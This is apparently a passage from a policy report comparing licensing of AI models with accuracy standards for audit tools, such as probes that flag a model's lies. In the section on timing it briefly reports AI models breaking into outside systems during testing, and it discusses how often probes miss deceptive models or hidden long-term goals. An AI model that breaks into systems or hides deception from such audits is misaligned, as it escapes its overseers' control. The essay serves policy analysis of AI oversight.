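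An audit firm would have to validate the example probe in full, because no published standard method exists. Retraining the probe for each new model would be awkward if the accreditation covered only a fixed list of methods. But accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods within a defined field if it validates each change.

The most useful requirement for statement B is that a laboratory that declares a pass must document its decision rule and take account of the risk of passing something that should fail. The example probe's makers would therefore have to document that a model that lies in one answer out of 100 would pass their limit of 120 flags about two times in three. A board that saw this figure would probably give a pass much less weight.

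The US government already has some of the programmes needed. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology runs an accreditation programme for laboratories, and FDA has a scheme for relying on accredited laboratories for some device tests, such as electrical safety. But ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation to be as extensive as the application needs, without setting a pass mark for each method. A developer that wants a clean result might ask its auditor for little validation, so an official body would still have to set the minimum performance for each use.

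### What would the regulator be approving?

People use the phrase "an FDA for AI" for two proposals. A government could license models, deciding which ones developers may release. Or it could set standards for audit tools, deciding how accurate a tool must be before anyone can use its result to support a safety claim. It could set these standards without licensing models, and the objections to the two proposals differ.

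In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), but political opinion later turned against regulation. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They do not rule it out for AI, but they find several places where it fits badly.

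One objection to an FDA model is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a known molecule that patients take in a stated dose, but a language model changes when somebody trains it further, connects it to new tools or rewrites its instructions. The danger may come from the combination of model, tools and instructions, so regulators who approved the model alone might learn little about the system people end up using.

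Legislators can avoid part of this problem by defining models by the computing power used to train them, but better methods could then let a developer build an equally dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the rules to cover such a model.

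This objection is much weaker against standards for audit tools. A firm can specify its probe's layer, threshold, training procedure and intended use, and it can identify the exact weights of the model it tested. The probe has to change with the model, but a reviewing body can require new evidence each time without a general definition of dangerous AI.

Licensing also has a timing problem, because AI models can do harm before release. A drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, so a regulator can prevent most of the harm by controlling its sale. But AI models have already broken into outside systems during tests, including before release. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require testing before internal use, and the FRONTIER Act's assessments also cover internal use. This timing problem does apply to audit tools. The example probe's context of use starts after training has finished, so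 its evidence would not support using it to monitor a model still in training.

### Harms that nobody can count

Approval also requires a regulator to weigh benefits against risks. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI presents Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people cannot put reliable probabilities on the possible outcomes. Drug trials work best for harms that happen often enough to count. If a harm never occurs in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one release in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe would therefore take about 30,000 releases without one.

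The FRONTIER Act has this problem. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe for a new frontier model, so two reasonable officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

FDA's defenders can reply that the agency also approves drugs without knowing all their rare harms. A trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. FDA approves the drug anyway, watches for reports of harm and withdraws it if necessary. That is a good answer for ordinary AI harms, such as software that corrupts a customer's files, but a poor one for a disaster that nobody could reverse.

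The error rates of audit tools are easier to measure. If a probe catches all 29 models in a random sample of models with one kind of flaw, evaluators can be 95% confident that it catches more than 90% of such models (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). The deeper uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. The objection is therefore weak for lies that logs can confirm, but strong for hidden long-term goals.

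Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks may spread beyond the original product and that many companies may share responsibility for a system. A doctor can discuss a drug's side effects with the patient who will take it, but people harmed by an AI model may never have used it. An audit tool's mistakes can hurt the same people. A board might accept a high miss rate because it would bear only part of the harm, which is a good reason for someone other than the board or its auditor to set the maximum miss rate.

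### Capture and political misuse

Libertarian critics, including the Cato Institute, worry that large companies would capture an AI regulator or that politicians would misuse it. A licensing agency could hold up a product worth billions of dollars, so companies would have a strong reason to influence its staff. An administration could also use the agency to reward allies or punish opponents. Vague criteria would make this hard to detect, because a license refused for corrupt reasons could look as if it had been refused out of caution.

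People on the left share some of these fears. The Center for American Progress argues that President Trump already controls the release of frontier models through the equivalent of a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists article on a clearinghouse adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A new regulator might therefore be less protected from the White House than its designers intended, which makes the reports about the Commerce Department's centre more worrying.

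The best reply is that if the White House is already using this power, Congress cannot prevent it by refusing to pass a law. A statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. But it would also make the power permanent, and companies could spend years lobbying the officials who held it. The objection to licensing therefore remains serious, even if the law is well written.

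This objection applies less strongly to audit tools, because anyone with the answer key could confirm a score, such as a probe catching 24 of 30 flawed models. Officials could still abuse their power when choosing the models. They might leave out a flaw common in a favoured company's models, or define deception so broadly that it included political opinions they disliked. Large audit firms might also lobby for tests so expensive that only they could afford them.

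Because of these risks, powers should be divided among separate bodies, which Executive Order 14409 does not do. One body could write the performance standard, another could hold the secret test cases, and a third could decide what to do about the model. The body that writes the standard should publish its reasons.

### Cost and delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the drug approval law in 1962. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Later comparisons with Britain suggested that the law had caused only part of the fall.

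More funding can shorten reviews. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs then fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But the fees also made FDA depend on the industry it regulates, so reducing delays this way can make regulatory capture more likely.

Fourteen months would still be far too long for a model that its developer may replace within a few months. The bills would also take a while to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write licensing rules. Existing developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the first suitable one is licensed. That also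 adds up to about 18 months, or longer if licensing is slow.

The cost of review is a weaker objection for the largest developers. FDA's full approval fee of $636,732 is less than 0.01% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent on AI to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A small audit firm would find the fee much harder to pay. Reduced fees, like those FDA offers small businesses, would help, as would a shared collection of test models, so that each firm did not have to build its own.

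Delay does less damage when the standard applies to the tool rather than the model. A developer waiting for a decision on the example probe could still release its model, but could not cite the probe's score as a reason for doing so. If a law made an accepted audit a condition of release, however, a slow review of the probe would also delay the model, and officials would be under pressure to accept a weak tool.

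### Evidence that companies would not otherwise collect

Supporters of approval rules argue that the rules both keep bad products off the market and make companies produce knowledge they would otherwise have no reason to pay for. Drug regulation offers good evidence for this. Until 1962, American drug makers did not have to prove to FDA that their products worked. Congress then required this proof, including for drugs FDA had approved since 1938. By 1984 FDA had finished reviewing about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, and ordinary use had not exposed the problem.

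Carpenter makes a broader version of the argument in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The FDA's control over which drugs could be sold helped it shape how researchers test them, including the sequence of trial phases. Companies adopted these methods because they needed approval, and the methods then spread through medical research.

Audit tools have a similar gap in their evidence. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to pay an auditor to find out how often a clean result is wrong. An audit firm that published a miss rate of 30% might lose customers to a rival that had never measured its own. Researchers have done some testing for free, as in *AuditBench*, but they test their own tools on the models they can get, not each firm's finished product on the model it will audit. If every firm had to report its miss rate, firms that measured theirs would no longer be at a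 disadvantage to firms that hadn't.

The argument also supports licensing AI models, since a developer that needed a licence would have to produce more safety evidence. But if a licence depends on an audit, the regulator first needs to know how often the audit tool is wrong. Standards for audit tools could provide that information before Congress decides whether to license models.

Companies may collect only the evidence that a rule requires, so the rules would have to change as researchers found new weaknesses. The results would also have to be public. FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each device it approves, which lets outsiders compare tests and question its decisions. Classified results, like those under Executive Order 14409, may help the government decide about a model, but they do not help other auditors build a better tool.
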